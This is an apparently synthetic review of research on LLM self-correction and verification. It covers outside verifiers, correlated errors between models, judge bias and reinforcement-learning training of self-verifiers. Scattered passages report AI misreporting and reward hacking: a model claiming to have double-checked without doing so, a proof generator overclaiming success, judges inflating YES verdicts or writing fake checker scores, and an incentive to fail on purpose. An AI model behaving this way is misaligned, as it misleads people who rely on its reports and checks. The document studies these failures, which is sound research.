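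Drafts often become stable after repeated revision. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), GPT-5.5 repeatedly revised the abstracts of research papers, and its edits quickly shrank until the text was nearly stable. Small edits are therefore a reasonable sign that more polishing is pointless, but they don't show that the text is accurate.

In *The Mirror Loop* (2025), a small and informal study, three inexpensive models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, revised their answers for ten rounds on arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection tasks, for a total of 144 sequences. Without outside information, the change from one draft to the next fell by 55% between the early and late rounds, but accuracy did not improve on tasks that had a correct answer. In other sequences, the third round included one outside check, such as a calculation, a factual lookup or a run of the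 code. The change between drafts then rose by 28% and did not fall to zero in later rounds. This is weak evidence that one check makes later revisions better, because new material in a prompt would tend to change the text whether or not it helped.

**Estimated gain** is the only one of these rules that directly weighs repairs against damage, but the estimates can be badly wrong, as they were for Llama-3-8B. Zhang tried a simpler version, in which a small program uses the first answer to determine whether the model should revise. Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% on BoolQ with its first answers, 72.3% when it always revised and 86.0% with the program. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, the program left accuracy at 56.1%, although always revising would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records don't confirm that every test used data separate from the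 data used to build the program.

An outside test gives the loop information that the model may lack, and it lets the loop stop revising an answer once it passes. Huang and colleagues used the correct labels this way in their experiment. But the model may not fix an error even after the test finds it. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models persisted with wrong answers despite targeted critiques from a critic with access to the correct answers.

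A model can correct an error more easily when the feedback includes the missing fact. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), a system flagged doubtful claims about chemistry and gave the model a reference value to use in rewriting them. The model corrected 80% to 97% of the flagged claims that were wrong, depending on the type of claim. The share of wrong claims that the system flagged varied more, from 19% to 94%, so the differences in improvement between types came mostly from how well the system found errors.

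## Self-critique compared with an outside verifier

The chemistry system could correct its claims because it looked up values that the model didn't have. A plain self-critique loop has no source for such values, but a check at a higher level of the system, outside the generating call, can have one. Such a check also has drawbacks, and some of the arguments for it apply only to certain kinds of verifier.

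### The case for a separate verifier

A separate verifier may make different mistakes from the generator. A program that checks arithmetic doesn't rely on a learned sense of what looks plausible, so a wrong answer is no more likely to pass because it looks right. This argument for a separate verifier is much weaker when the verifier is a new call to the same model, which has the same gaps in its knowledge.

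A separate verifier also isn't anchored to the reasoning behind the answer. Song argues that the instructions, intermediate steps and design decisions in a long conversation anchor a model's judgement, so it justifies its work instead of examining it. The self-correction blind spot is consistent with this, since models corrected more errors in a user's message than in their own replies.

Tools and sources give a verifier information that rereading can't. The generator could use the same tools, so this is an argument for access to information, but a separate verifier lets the developer make sure that the lookup happens. For example, one Claude session drafted Song's own paper, and a fresh session found 15 errors in it. Another fresh session then found that 7 of the 15 reference entries had invented or incorrect author names. Even so, the first published version cited Tsui's blind-spot paper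 for figures that do not appear in it. Song removed them in the second version, after checking every citation against its source.

The generator can't skip a check that another component controls. A model told to double-check its answer may write that it has done so without actually checking, as Claude 3 Opus did with the Alice puzzle. If a program holds the answer back until a verifier accepts it, the check always runs, even if the verifier is bad.

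Finally, developers can change a separate verifier's rules without retraining the generator. In *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?*, Brodsky describes SOFAI ("Slow and Fast AI"), an IBM design in which a fast solver, such as a language model, answers first. A separate module evaluates the answer and can send it back for revision or pass the problem to a slower solver that often works from explicit rules. Evaluators compare answers with company policies or ethical standards. A firm can define different evaluators for different jurisdictions, and if a guideline changes, developers update only the evaluator. The article is IBM's account of its own research and gives no measurements of how well this works.

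### The case against

Every extra check takes time and money, and so does every new attempt after a rejection. The check is often cheaper than the attempt. Song estimates that a fresh review takes about 5,000 tokens, compared with more than 50,000 for a typical session that produces the work.

For many tasks, nobody has a specification that a program could check outputs against. A few lines of code can check whether a sudoku grid is valid, but no such rule exists for a good essay. Even where a rule is possible, someone has to write it, or write a simulator to use instead.

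A weak verifier can be worse than none, because it sends right answers back for revision and its approval can make users trust wrong ones.

A separate reviewer may also lack useful knowledge. The generator may know that the user asked for an unusual format or ruled out the obvious solution, and a reviewer who sees only the result could mistake either for an error. Song's experiment gives a little evidence on this. Reviewers that saw only the finished work found 27% of the planted errors, and those that also saw the original request found 22%, so the extra context didn't help. But the fresh reviewers had the most trouble with errors about a piece's intended environment, where context should matter most. They found 13% of these, compared with 18% for a review in the original session. Song did not test whether that difference was more than chance.

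### GPT-4 as its own critic

The most informative comparison of self-critique with an outside verifier comes from Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. They used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so the scores are now history, but the experiment changes one part of the loop at a time. It uses three kinds of problem that a program can check exactly:

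- In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. The checker evaluates the expression.
- In graph colouring, the player gives each point in a network one of a fixed number of colours, so that no two linked points match. The checker looks at every link.
- In STRIPS planning, the player finds a series of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Each action has conditions that must hold before it and effects that follow from it. A program called VAL works through the plan and confirms that every action is possible and that the last one reaches the goal.

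The planning problems came from Blocksworld, where the task is to stack blocks in a given arrangement, and from Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises the same task with unrelated words.

Each test had 100 problems. In the loops, GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds, and the prompt included all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them. Either GPT-4 or a program judged the attempts. Stechly and colleagues also varied how much feedback the program gave about GPT-4's errors. In the simplest version, GPT-4 got no feedback, and the system resent the original prompt until the program accepted an answer.

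| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no check | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-4 judges and criticises itself | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Program reports only right or wrong | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Program also names the first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Program names every error | not tested | 34% | 83% | 6% |
| Same prompt, up to 15 tries, program picks | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
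| Same prompt, up to 25 tries, program picks | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |
| Most common of 15 answers | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |

Self-critique lowered the score on every task except Blocksworld, and false rejections explain the worst results. GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings (96%) and 100 of 103 correct plans in Mystery Blocksworld (97%). At that rate, it would accept fewer than one of the 16 colourings it got right at the first attempt and send the rest back for revision. It judged better in the Game of 24, where it rejected 21% of correct answers and accepted 10% of wrong ones, and in Blocksworld, where the figures were 15% and 19%.

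The written criticism was often wrong too. In graph colouring, GPT-4 cited edges that didn't exist. In the Game of 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of the expressions that do equal 24 but called only 79.1% of them correct, so it rejected some answers even after calculating them correctly.

Retrying without feedback gave much of the benefit of an outside verifier. With 15 tries, it achieved about 70% of the best feedback loop's gain in the Game of 24, 60% in Blocksworld and all of it in graph colouring. It also used much less text, because the prompt in a feedback loop gets longer with every attempt. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the amount of feedback made little difference. This holds for three of the tests, but in Blocksworld the score rose from 60% to 87% when the verifier identified the first error.

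The vote did badly even though it also used 15 answers. Voting suits these problems poorly because most have many correct solutions, so correct answers can split the vote, whereas a verifier needs only one correct answer.

Retrying has a limit that no verifier can remove. If GPT-4 had a 16% chance on every graph, at least one of 15 tries would succeed

$$1 - (1 - 0.16)^{15} \approx 93\%$$

of the time. The actual figure was 40%, so for many graphs its chance must have been close to zero. A verifier that makes no errors raises a system to its oracle accuracy for that number of tries, but it can't find a solution that the generator never proposes.

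### What an approval was worth in 2023

*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) reports an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 attempted 100 Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 solved 40 with a single answer, 55 when it criticised its own plans and 88 when VAL, an outside verifier, checked them. The paper notes that the gain from 40 to 55 may come partly from the extra attempts rather than the criticism.

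GPT-4 approved 92 of its own final plans, but 38 of those were wrong, so an approved plan worked only 59% of the time. With VAL as the outside verifier, 12 problems remained unsolved, but the system never approved a plan that VAL had found invalid. Reporting a failure is usually much less dangerous than approving a wrong plan.

As the verifier, GPT-4 approved 38 of the 45 wrong plans (84%) left when the loop ended. This figure overstates how often it would accept a wrong plan in general. The loop replaces any plan the verifier rejects, so most of the wrong plans left at the end are ones it accepted. In the later experiment, GPT-4 judged a separate set of plans and accepted 19% of the wrong ones.

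### The LLM-Modulo design

These results led the same research group, at Arizona State University, to a general design. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, treat the language model as a source of ideas and leave the decision on correctness to outside verifiers, which they call critics. The process has five steps:

1. The user completes the description of the problem, with help from the model.
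2. The model proposes a solution.
3. A translator, which can also be a language model, rewrites the solution in the format that each critic needs.
4. The critics examine it. "Hard" critics check correctness, for example with VAL, a unit test or a limit on the budget. "Soft" critics check style and preferences, and may be language models.
5. If every hard critic accepts, the system can return the solution. Otherwise, a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt and the process returns to step 2.

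Besides passing on feedback, the controller can change the prompt to push the model towards a different kind of solution, which matters when the model keeps proposing variations on one bad idea.

People approve the rules for a type of problem and clarify individual requests, but they don't guide the model from one attempt to the next. Guiding it would take time and risk the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. A person who knows the answer may steer the model towards it with hints, and the model then gets credit for the person's knowledge. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) adds that such prompting is of doubtful value when the person doesn't know the answer and can't check it.

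The guarantee comes entirely from the hard critics. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024), which tests the design on scheduling problems, claims only that the critics accept every solution the system produces. The language model may have helped write those critics, and although Kambhampati and colleagues ask human experts to approve the critics' rules, an expert can miss a mistake. The translation in step 3 is another weak point, because a program can check the translated plan's syntax, but that plan may still differ from the one the user will read.

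GPT-4 did well with this kind of loop on familiar problems. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 received feedback from VAL on problems it had failed at the first attempt. It then solved 82% of those in Blocksworld and 70% of those in Logistics, a domain about moving packages. It solved only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, because it rarely proposed a plausible plan. Kambhampati and colleagues report roughly a sixfold improvement on a travel-planning benchmark where GPT-3.5 had solved 0.7% of the problems, but nearly all the problems remained unsolved.

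If a problem is formal enough for a program to check, a program may also be able to solve it without a language model. Kambhampati and colleagues agree that a conventional planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient where it applies, but they argue that LLM-Modulo covers more problems, because each critic checks only one aspect of a solution and no single program has to handle the whole request. That argument makes sense for planning a holiday with a budget and vague preferences, but it is a weak reason to use a language model for block-stacking problems, which conventional planners can already solve.

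### Reasoning models with a verifier

Better reasoning could make an outside verifier unnecessary. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* by putting each of OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in a loop with an outside verifier, usually for no more than ten rounds. The costs are for the whole set of problems.

| Task | o1-preview alone | o1-preview with verifier | Cost alone | Cost with verifier | o1-mini alone | o1-mini with verifier |
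|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, plans of 20 or more steps | 24% | 98% | $52 | $139 | 1% | 10% |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 13% | 44% | $43 | $203 | 11% | 13% |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 64% | 94% | $27 | $56 | 50% | 84% |
| Travel planning | 10% | 65% | $68 | $432 | 2% | 41% |
| Trips through ten cities | 4% | 15.5% | $131 | $535 | 1% | 3.5% |

The verifier raised o1-preview's score on every task, at two to six times the cost. On four of the five tasks, the stronger model gained more from it than the weaker one. Both models had the same verifiers, so the difference comes from the generator, which has to propose a right answer before a verifier can accept it. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may need less help with these problems.

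Spending more on the generator wasn't always the best choice. On a calendar-scheduling test, o1-mini alone scored 94% for $2.70. GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model without o1's long reasoning, scored 97% for $2.48 with up to 50 rounds of checking. On the ordinary Blocksworld problems, the conventional planner Fast Downward solved every one, averaging 0.12 seconds each.

Valmeekam and colleagues also gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld problems that had no solution. It recognised that 27 were unsolvable and wrote a complete but impossible plan for 54. VAL would reject those plans, but rejecting a plan doesn't show that the problem has no solution. Showing that takes a different kind of verifier. A loop with VAL would retry until it reached its limit, and the user wouldn't know whether the problem was impossible or just too hard for the model.

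### Choosing among eight answers

A system that generates several samples has to choose among them, even if it doesn't revise them. In *The Self-Verification Cliff* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Jain tested how well models make this choice on 86 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. Each answer is a whole number, so a program can grade it exactly. The models produced eight samples per problem and then used their own judgement to select one.

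GPT-5.4-mini had at least one right answer among its samples on 54.7% of the problems (its oracle accuracy) but selected a right one on only 41.9%. Jain calculates that it gained 36% of its headroom up to oracle accuracy. If he measures headroom from the accuracy of a single sample, that accuracy must have been about 35%, so self-selection added about seven points out of a possible 20. Gemini-3.5-flash gained 43% of its headroom. Majority voting didn't close the gap either.

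Jain then used other models to select the answer. Compared with self-selection, a stronger verifier from another family raised the score by 3.5 points, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. On 86 problems, that is three more correct selections and two fewer, differences that could easily be due to chance. The result is therefore weak support for Jain's claim that an outside verifier must be at least as capable as the generator. He also found a larger gap for the better of the two generators, and concludes that the gap widens as models improve. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and both are smaller, cheaper models that their developers sell alongside larger ones.

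The gap between having a right answer and choosing it is better supported, because the right answer was not chosen on 11 of the 47 problems that GPT-5.4-mini solved at least once. The stronger outside model recovered only about three of those 11.

### Whether another language model is outside enough

A second model is useful as a verifier only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. They used published answers from 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, and from 349 models to about 12,000 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard.

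When two models both answered a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others, for people as well as models, so the excess agreement may not come from shared training data. Whatever its cause, the overlap matters to anyone who wants to use one model to check another.

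Suppose the verifier answers the question itself and accepts the generator's answer if the two match. Let $q$ be the chance that the verifier is wrong when the generator is wrong, and $s$ the chance that their wrong answers are the same. The false acceptance rate is then

$$A = q \times s$$

If the verifier also fails half of the questions that the generator fails ($q$ = 50%), an overlap $s$ of 60% gives a false acceptance rate of 30%, and an overlap of 33% gives 17%. A more capable verifier lowers $q$, but Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models overlap more, even when they come from different companies. Their statistical model for HELM predicts an overlap of about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. This rise in $s$ offsets some of the benefit of a better verifier, although a large enough fall in $q$ would outweigh it.

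Models from the same company or with the same base architecture also tended to share more errors, so a developer should avoid pairing models known to be related. This isn't always enough, because Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both failed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Manrique and colleagues, who also found heavy overlap on questions about Colombian law, conclude that reliability has to come from better models or outside sources, not from agreement between models.

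Kim and colleagues also used the best models as judges, and counted an answer as right whenever it matched the judge's own. This overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially ones from the same company, because mistakes they shared with the judge counted as right. It underestimated the accuracy of stronger models, because their right answers counted as wrong when the judge had made a mistake.

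A judge that reads a free-form answer has more to go on than a match with its own choice. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether such judges still favour models that resemble them. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so Goel and colleagues designed a measure that removes this effect. In its simplest form, for models with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ on questions with $m$ options, the agreement expected by chance is

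$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{m-1}$$

and the similarity is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Two models that are each 80% accurate on four-option questions should agree 65% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their similarity is 0.42. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a narrow preference counts less than a strong one.

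Nine models judged 39 models' answers to MMLU-Pro questions without access to the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. After controlling for the accuracy of the judged model, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51% to 41%.

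In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even across developers. They acknowledge that their results are correlations. Proving that similarity causes the favouritism would require making a model less similar to its judge without changing its ability, and nobody knows how to do that. Both this study and Kim and colleagues' study used models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact overlaps may have changed.

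### A fresh context with the same weights

Hiding the earlier conversation is the easiest way to separate the reviewer from the writer, and Song tested this directly with Claude Opus 4.6. The main score, F1, combines the share of planted errors a reviewer found with the share of its complaints that were real. Reviews in fresh sessions scored 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for a single review in the original session and 21.7% for a second review there.

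The fresh session's lead over the second review in the old session is statistically significant ($p = 0.004$), but its lead over the single review is not ($p = 0.26$). The second review's main problem was false alarms, as only 21% of its complaints matched a planted error. So if a developer wants another review, it seems better to run it in a fresh session.

Even the clearer result may instead be due to a difference in language. The material and the original session's reviews were in Korean, but the fresh sessions reviewed in English, and Claude may reason better in English. However, the scoring program compared complaints with a Korean answer key, which could have put the English reviews at a disadvantage. Song also left out one run of the single review because its records may not have been the model's own output. Including that run would have made the fresh session's lead significant, so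 the conclusion depends partly on the choice to exclude it. None of the methods found more than about 28% of the planted errors.

### Separation, capability and soundness

The self-critique loop that Stechly and colleagues tested had some separation, because GPT-4 judged each attempt in a new query, but it solved only 2% of the graph-colouring problems. When a program did the checking instead and also named the first error, the loop solved 37%. This result and the small differences Song found suggest that separation alone adds little accuracy. Separation does guarantee that the check runs and that developers can change it.

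A stronger generator gives the verifier more correct answers to find, as happened with the two o1 models. A stronger verifier should make fewer mistakes, but the direct evidence here is Jain's three extra problems, and errors that the verifier shares with the generator reduce the benefit.

The largest measured gains came from exact programs, which did more than soundness requires. A sound verifier accepts no wrong answers, but it may still reject right ones. On graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 96% of right answers. If it had still done so but made no false acceptances, every colouring the system returned would be valid, but the system would solve at most about 10% of the problems in 15 tries, assuming each verdict were independent. The exact program also accepted every right colouring, and with it the system solved 40%. On that task, most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from recognising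 right answers, while soundness made the accepted answers trustworthy.

In the Game of 24, false acceptances did more of the damage. GPT-4 got 5% of its first attempts right, accepted 79% of right answers and accepted 10% of wrong ones. The chance that an accepted first attempt is right is therefore about

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.79}{0.05 \times 0.79 + 0.95 \times 0.10} \approx 29\%$$

If GPT-4 had accepted every right answer, this figure would have risen only to about 34%, because wrong attempts are much more common than right ones. Halving its false acceptances would have raised the figure to about 45%. A developer whose generator is usually wrong should therefore work on reducing false acceptances first.

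## Training a model to verify its own answers

GPT-4 was bad at checking graph colourings, but nobody had trained it to do this. If training can fix this, a developer may not need a separate verifier at run time, and the model can catch a mistake before building on it. The developer needs known answers or expert grades only during training.

The main methods use reinforcement learning. The model writes several outputs for a prompt, each output gets a score called a reward, and training makes the better-scoring outputs more likely. In a common version, the weight given to output $i$ is

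$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. Only differences within the group matter, so the model learns nothing from a prompt on which every output gets the same reward. The reward also has to track correctness, and the outside information that ties it to correctness is the training's anchor.

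### Rewarding a better second attempt

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes SCoRe, an early success from Google DeepMind. Without this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on competition maths problems fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it reconsidered its answers. Fine-tuning on examples of corrections mostly taught it to leave its answers unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning had the same effect, because a model can get the same reward on the training problems by answering correctly the first time and changing nothing.

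SCoRe makes that strategy less attractive in two stages. In the first, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, and the second also gets a bonus of

$$\alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

where $r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The bonus rewards repairs and penalises changes that spoil a right answer. Kumar and colleagues suggest an $\alpha$ above 1, which creates an odd incentive. A wrong answer followed by a right one then earns $1 + \alpha$ in total, more than the 2 for two right answers, so the model could learn to fail first on purpose. That doesn't seem to have happened in maths, where first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus.

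After training, the second attempt raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%. The headline gain of 15.6 points is the difference between this 4.4-point rise and the original model's 11.2-point fall. Most of that gain came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, which happened on 15.8% of problems before training and 1.4% after. The share of problems that revision corrected rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. A model trained to answer just once scored 61.8%, about 2.6 points below the trained second attempt. The second attempt helped more in programming, where it raised accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6% on HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks.

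In training, the model's answers were checked against known answers for maths and with test programs for code. The model had neither when it revised its answers in the final evaluation.

### Rewarding only the verdict

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* tests a more surprising idea, which is to train a model only to judge solutions and see whether it also gets better at writing them. Each round of training has four steps:

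1. The model solves a batch of maths problems, and a program marks each solution by comparing its final answer with a reference answer.
2. The program drops problems that the model never solved and selects equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so approving everything would earn only half the possible reward.
3. The model reads each selected problem and solution and judges whether the solution is correct.
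4. The judgement earns a reward if it matches the program's mark.

The experiments used three small Qwen2.5 models. The first four columns of results show average accuracy and length on six maths benchmarks. The last three show how often each model correctly judged solutions by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Model size | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to verify | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to verify | Judging, untrained | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to verify |
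|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained only to verify answers solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and the largest used only about a quarter of the tokens. The smallest model had little to match, because training to solve raised its majority-vote score on MATH-500 only from 52.2% to 54.2%. Training to verify raised it to 55.2%. Training to verify takes extra computation, because the model has to write the solutions before it can judge them. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the 7B model its best average, 40.3%.

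The skill carries over to another model's answers, but verification training helps larger models less. It added 16.7 points for the smallest model and 5.0 for the largest, which did almost as well when trained only to solve problems. This is a fairly easy test of transfer, because the other model is also built on Qwen and all the problems are in maths.

After training, the smallest model's verdicts helped slightly when used alongside a vote, raising its MATH-500 score from 55.2% to 56.4%. Before training, adding its verdicts lowered its score on another benchmark, Minerva, from 14.3% to 10.7%. *V_1* (2026) reports better results from training a model to compare its answers in pairs than from training it to judge them one at a time.

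### DeepSeekMath-V2

A program can check a final answer against a known one, but a proof often has no final answer, and flawed reasoning can still reach the right number. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model to grade proofs and used its grades as the reward when training a model to write them.

**The verifier.** Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems and had a DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians graded a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Shao and colleagues then trained a verifier to list a proof's flaws and give it a score $s'$. The verifier's reward was $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s$ was the mathematician's grade.

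**The meta-verifier.** That reward covers only the score, so the verifier could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score for invented reasons. Mathematicians therefore graded the verifier's critiques as well, and the meta-verifier learned from those grades to judge whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. The verifier's new reward was the old one multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade. The average quality of its critiques, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The gain may be overstated, because the meta-verifier's grades were also part of the training reward.

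**The generator.** When asked to write a proof and evaluate it in the same response, the generator tended to claim success even if the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues trained it to do both jobs, starting from the verifier's weights. Leaving out a check on format, its reward was

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,m$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the generator's own score, and $m$ is the meta-verification grade for the generator's self-evaluation. With a perfect $m$, a fatally flawed proof earns a reward of 0.24 if the generator scores it as flawed and 0 if the generator scores it as complete. A correct proof that the generator also scores as correct earns 1. Accurate self-scoring therefore always increases the reward for a given proof, but recognizing a flawed proof never earns as much as producing a correct one.

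However, the formula doesn't reward expressing the right amount of doubt. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the proof is complete and a 40% chance that it is fatally flawed. Leaving $m$ aside, the expected value of the bracket is 0.6 for a claim of 1, 0.5 for a claim of 0.5 and 0.4 for a claim of 0. The generator does best by claiming that the proof is complete, although that claim would be wrong 40% of the time.

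As the generator improved, its errors became harder to spot and the verifier needed new training examples. At first, mathematicians graded these proofs with help from the verifier's critiques. In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure replaced the mathematicians. It generated many critiques of each proof, used meta-verification to check any flaws they reported, and gave the proof the lowest score supported by enough confirmed critiques. If no critique found a real flaw, the procedure labelled the proof correct, and it set aside unclear cases.

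Shao and colleagues say these labels agreed well with expert judgement. But if every critique misses a flaw, the proof gets a false "correct" label, and the next verifier learns to accept that kind of flaw.

For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each. It then revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 checks, for at most 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit for a fifth. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90.

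This is strong evidence that one set of weights can both write and check difficult proofs. The system still checked each proof at run time, though, using 4,096 critiques per problem before the first revision. Training made those critiques good enough to rely on, and both the verifier and the meta-verifier were first trained on human grades.

Wu and Raghunathan replace the human graders with reference solutions, which are cheaper, though someone still has to supply correct ones. Their model first critiques an attempt with the reference solution in view, and training then teaches it to produce similar critiques without the reference.

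### RecurSE

In *RecurSE*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge model without using known answers or human grades in the reward. The judge reads a text and a list of rules, explains its reasoning, and answers YES or NO for each rule. A checker with the same weights scores the explanation from 0 to 4, and this score is the judge's only reward. The checker receives the judge's new weights after every training step.

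In an earlier design, the checker also answered YES or NO, and the reward was its share of YES answers. This opened a shortcut. Because the two roles share weights, any update that makes the judge more likely to write YES also makes the checker more likely to do so. Liu and colleagues describe the checker's score as

$$S = aU + bB + \varepsilon$$

where $U$ is the quality of the judge's reasoning, $B$ is a general bias towards YES and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Training can raise $S$ by increasing either $U$ or $B$. With YES/NO checking, the average reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70 and the share of YES verdicts from 73% to 79%, but accuracy hardly moved. With the numerical score, the reward rose from 0.48 to 0.66, the share of YES verdicts fell slightly, and accuracy rose by 6.3 points.

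The numerical score closes only this one shortcut. A separate filter has to reject outputs in which the judge writes a fake checker score into its own explanation, and nothing in the reward shows whether the checker's scores are right. Liu and colleagues therefore used 100 prompts with human-verified labels to decide when to stop training. Every ten steps, they calculated a measure called Pairwise Advantage Validity (PAV):

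$$V = \frac{A + 2(1 - e)}{3}$$

$A$ is the judge's accuracy on these prompts, and $e$ is the checker's average error as a fraction of the 0–4 scale. The checker's error counts double because training depends on the difference between two scores, and the errors in both scores can add up.

For Qwen3.5-9B, $V$ peaked at 0.74 at step 130. By step 200, the judge's accuracy on the human-verified labels had risen further, but $e$ had gone from 0.26 to 0.33, which lowered $V$ to 0.70. Other tests show why the checker's error mattered:

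| Test | Before training | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-verified rules used for PAV | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| All rules for the same prompts, labelled by models | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| RubricBench (choosing the better response) | 76.0% | 79.1% | 77.8% |
| ProfBench (professional tasks) | 73.1% | 74.7% | 71.5% |
| CheckEval (correlation with human ratings of summaries) | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

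If Liu and colleagues had chosen the step with the highest accuracy on the human-verified rules, they would have stopped at step 180. By then, only two of the four outside benchmarks (the last four rows) were still above their starting values. But the evidence for PAV's advantage over plain accuracy comes from this one run. For a Gemma model, selecting by PAV or by accuracy gave the same step, and a larger Qwen model kept most of its gains to the end of a shorter run.

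The results are mixed for another claim by Liu and colleagues, that a checker that changes with the judge beats a fixed outside model. With a fixed 27B model as the checker, the judge did better on RubricBench and CheckEval but scored 79.8% on HealthBench, lower than before training. Rewarding the judge for agreeing with the majority of its own samples did much worse. Its accuracy on the human-verified rules peaked at 65.3% and ended at 56.5%, below where it started.

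### What happens without an anchor

A model trained on its own verdicts can approve more of its answers without getting more of them right. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B answer school maths problems, judge its answers without a reference answer, and train on those verdicts. The share it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while its true accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded the model for matching the known answer, approval didn't inflate and accuracy rose by three percentage points.

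Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by making the model answer without written reasoning. The gap between the approval rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so the largest possible gap shrinks as accuracy rises. When the model wrote out its reasoning, the gap was only about nine points.

Zhou also found a remedy that needs no outside labels. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging, its false acceptance rate fell from 71.9% to 1.2%. Using this method as the training reward prevented the inflation. It worked because the judge could solve about 93% of the problems that the generator got wrong. The judge presumably did better because only the generator had to answer without reasoning first. The method would probably help much less with Jin and colleagues' medical images, where answering the question again rarely exposed the error.

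Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) found a similar collapse in instruction following in *Soft-SVeRL*. The same model wrote responses and checked them against a list of requirements. After 400 steps of training on its own verdicts, its score on a benchmark with exact rules fell from 73.9% to 55.1%, a drop consistent with a verifier that approves nearly everything. To prevent this, the researchers added labelled examples to the verifier's training and a penalty for approving too freely.

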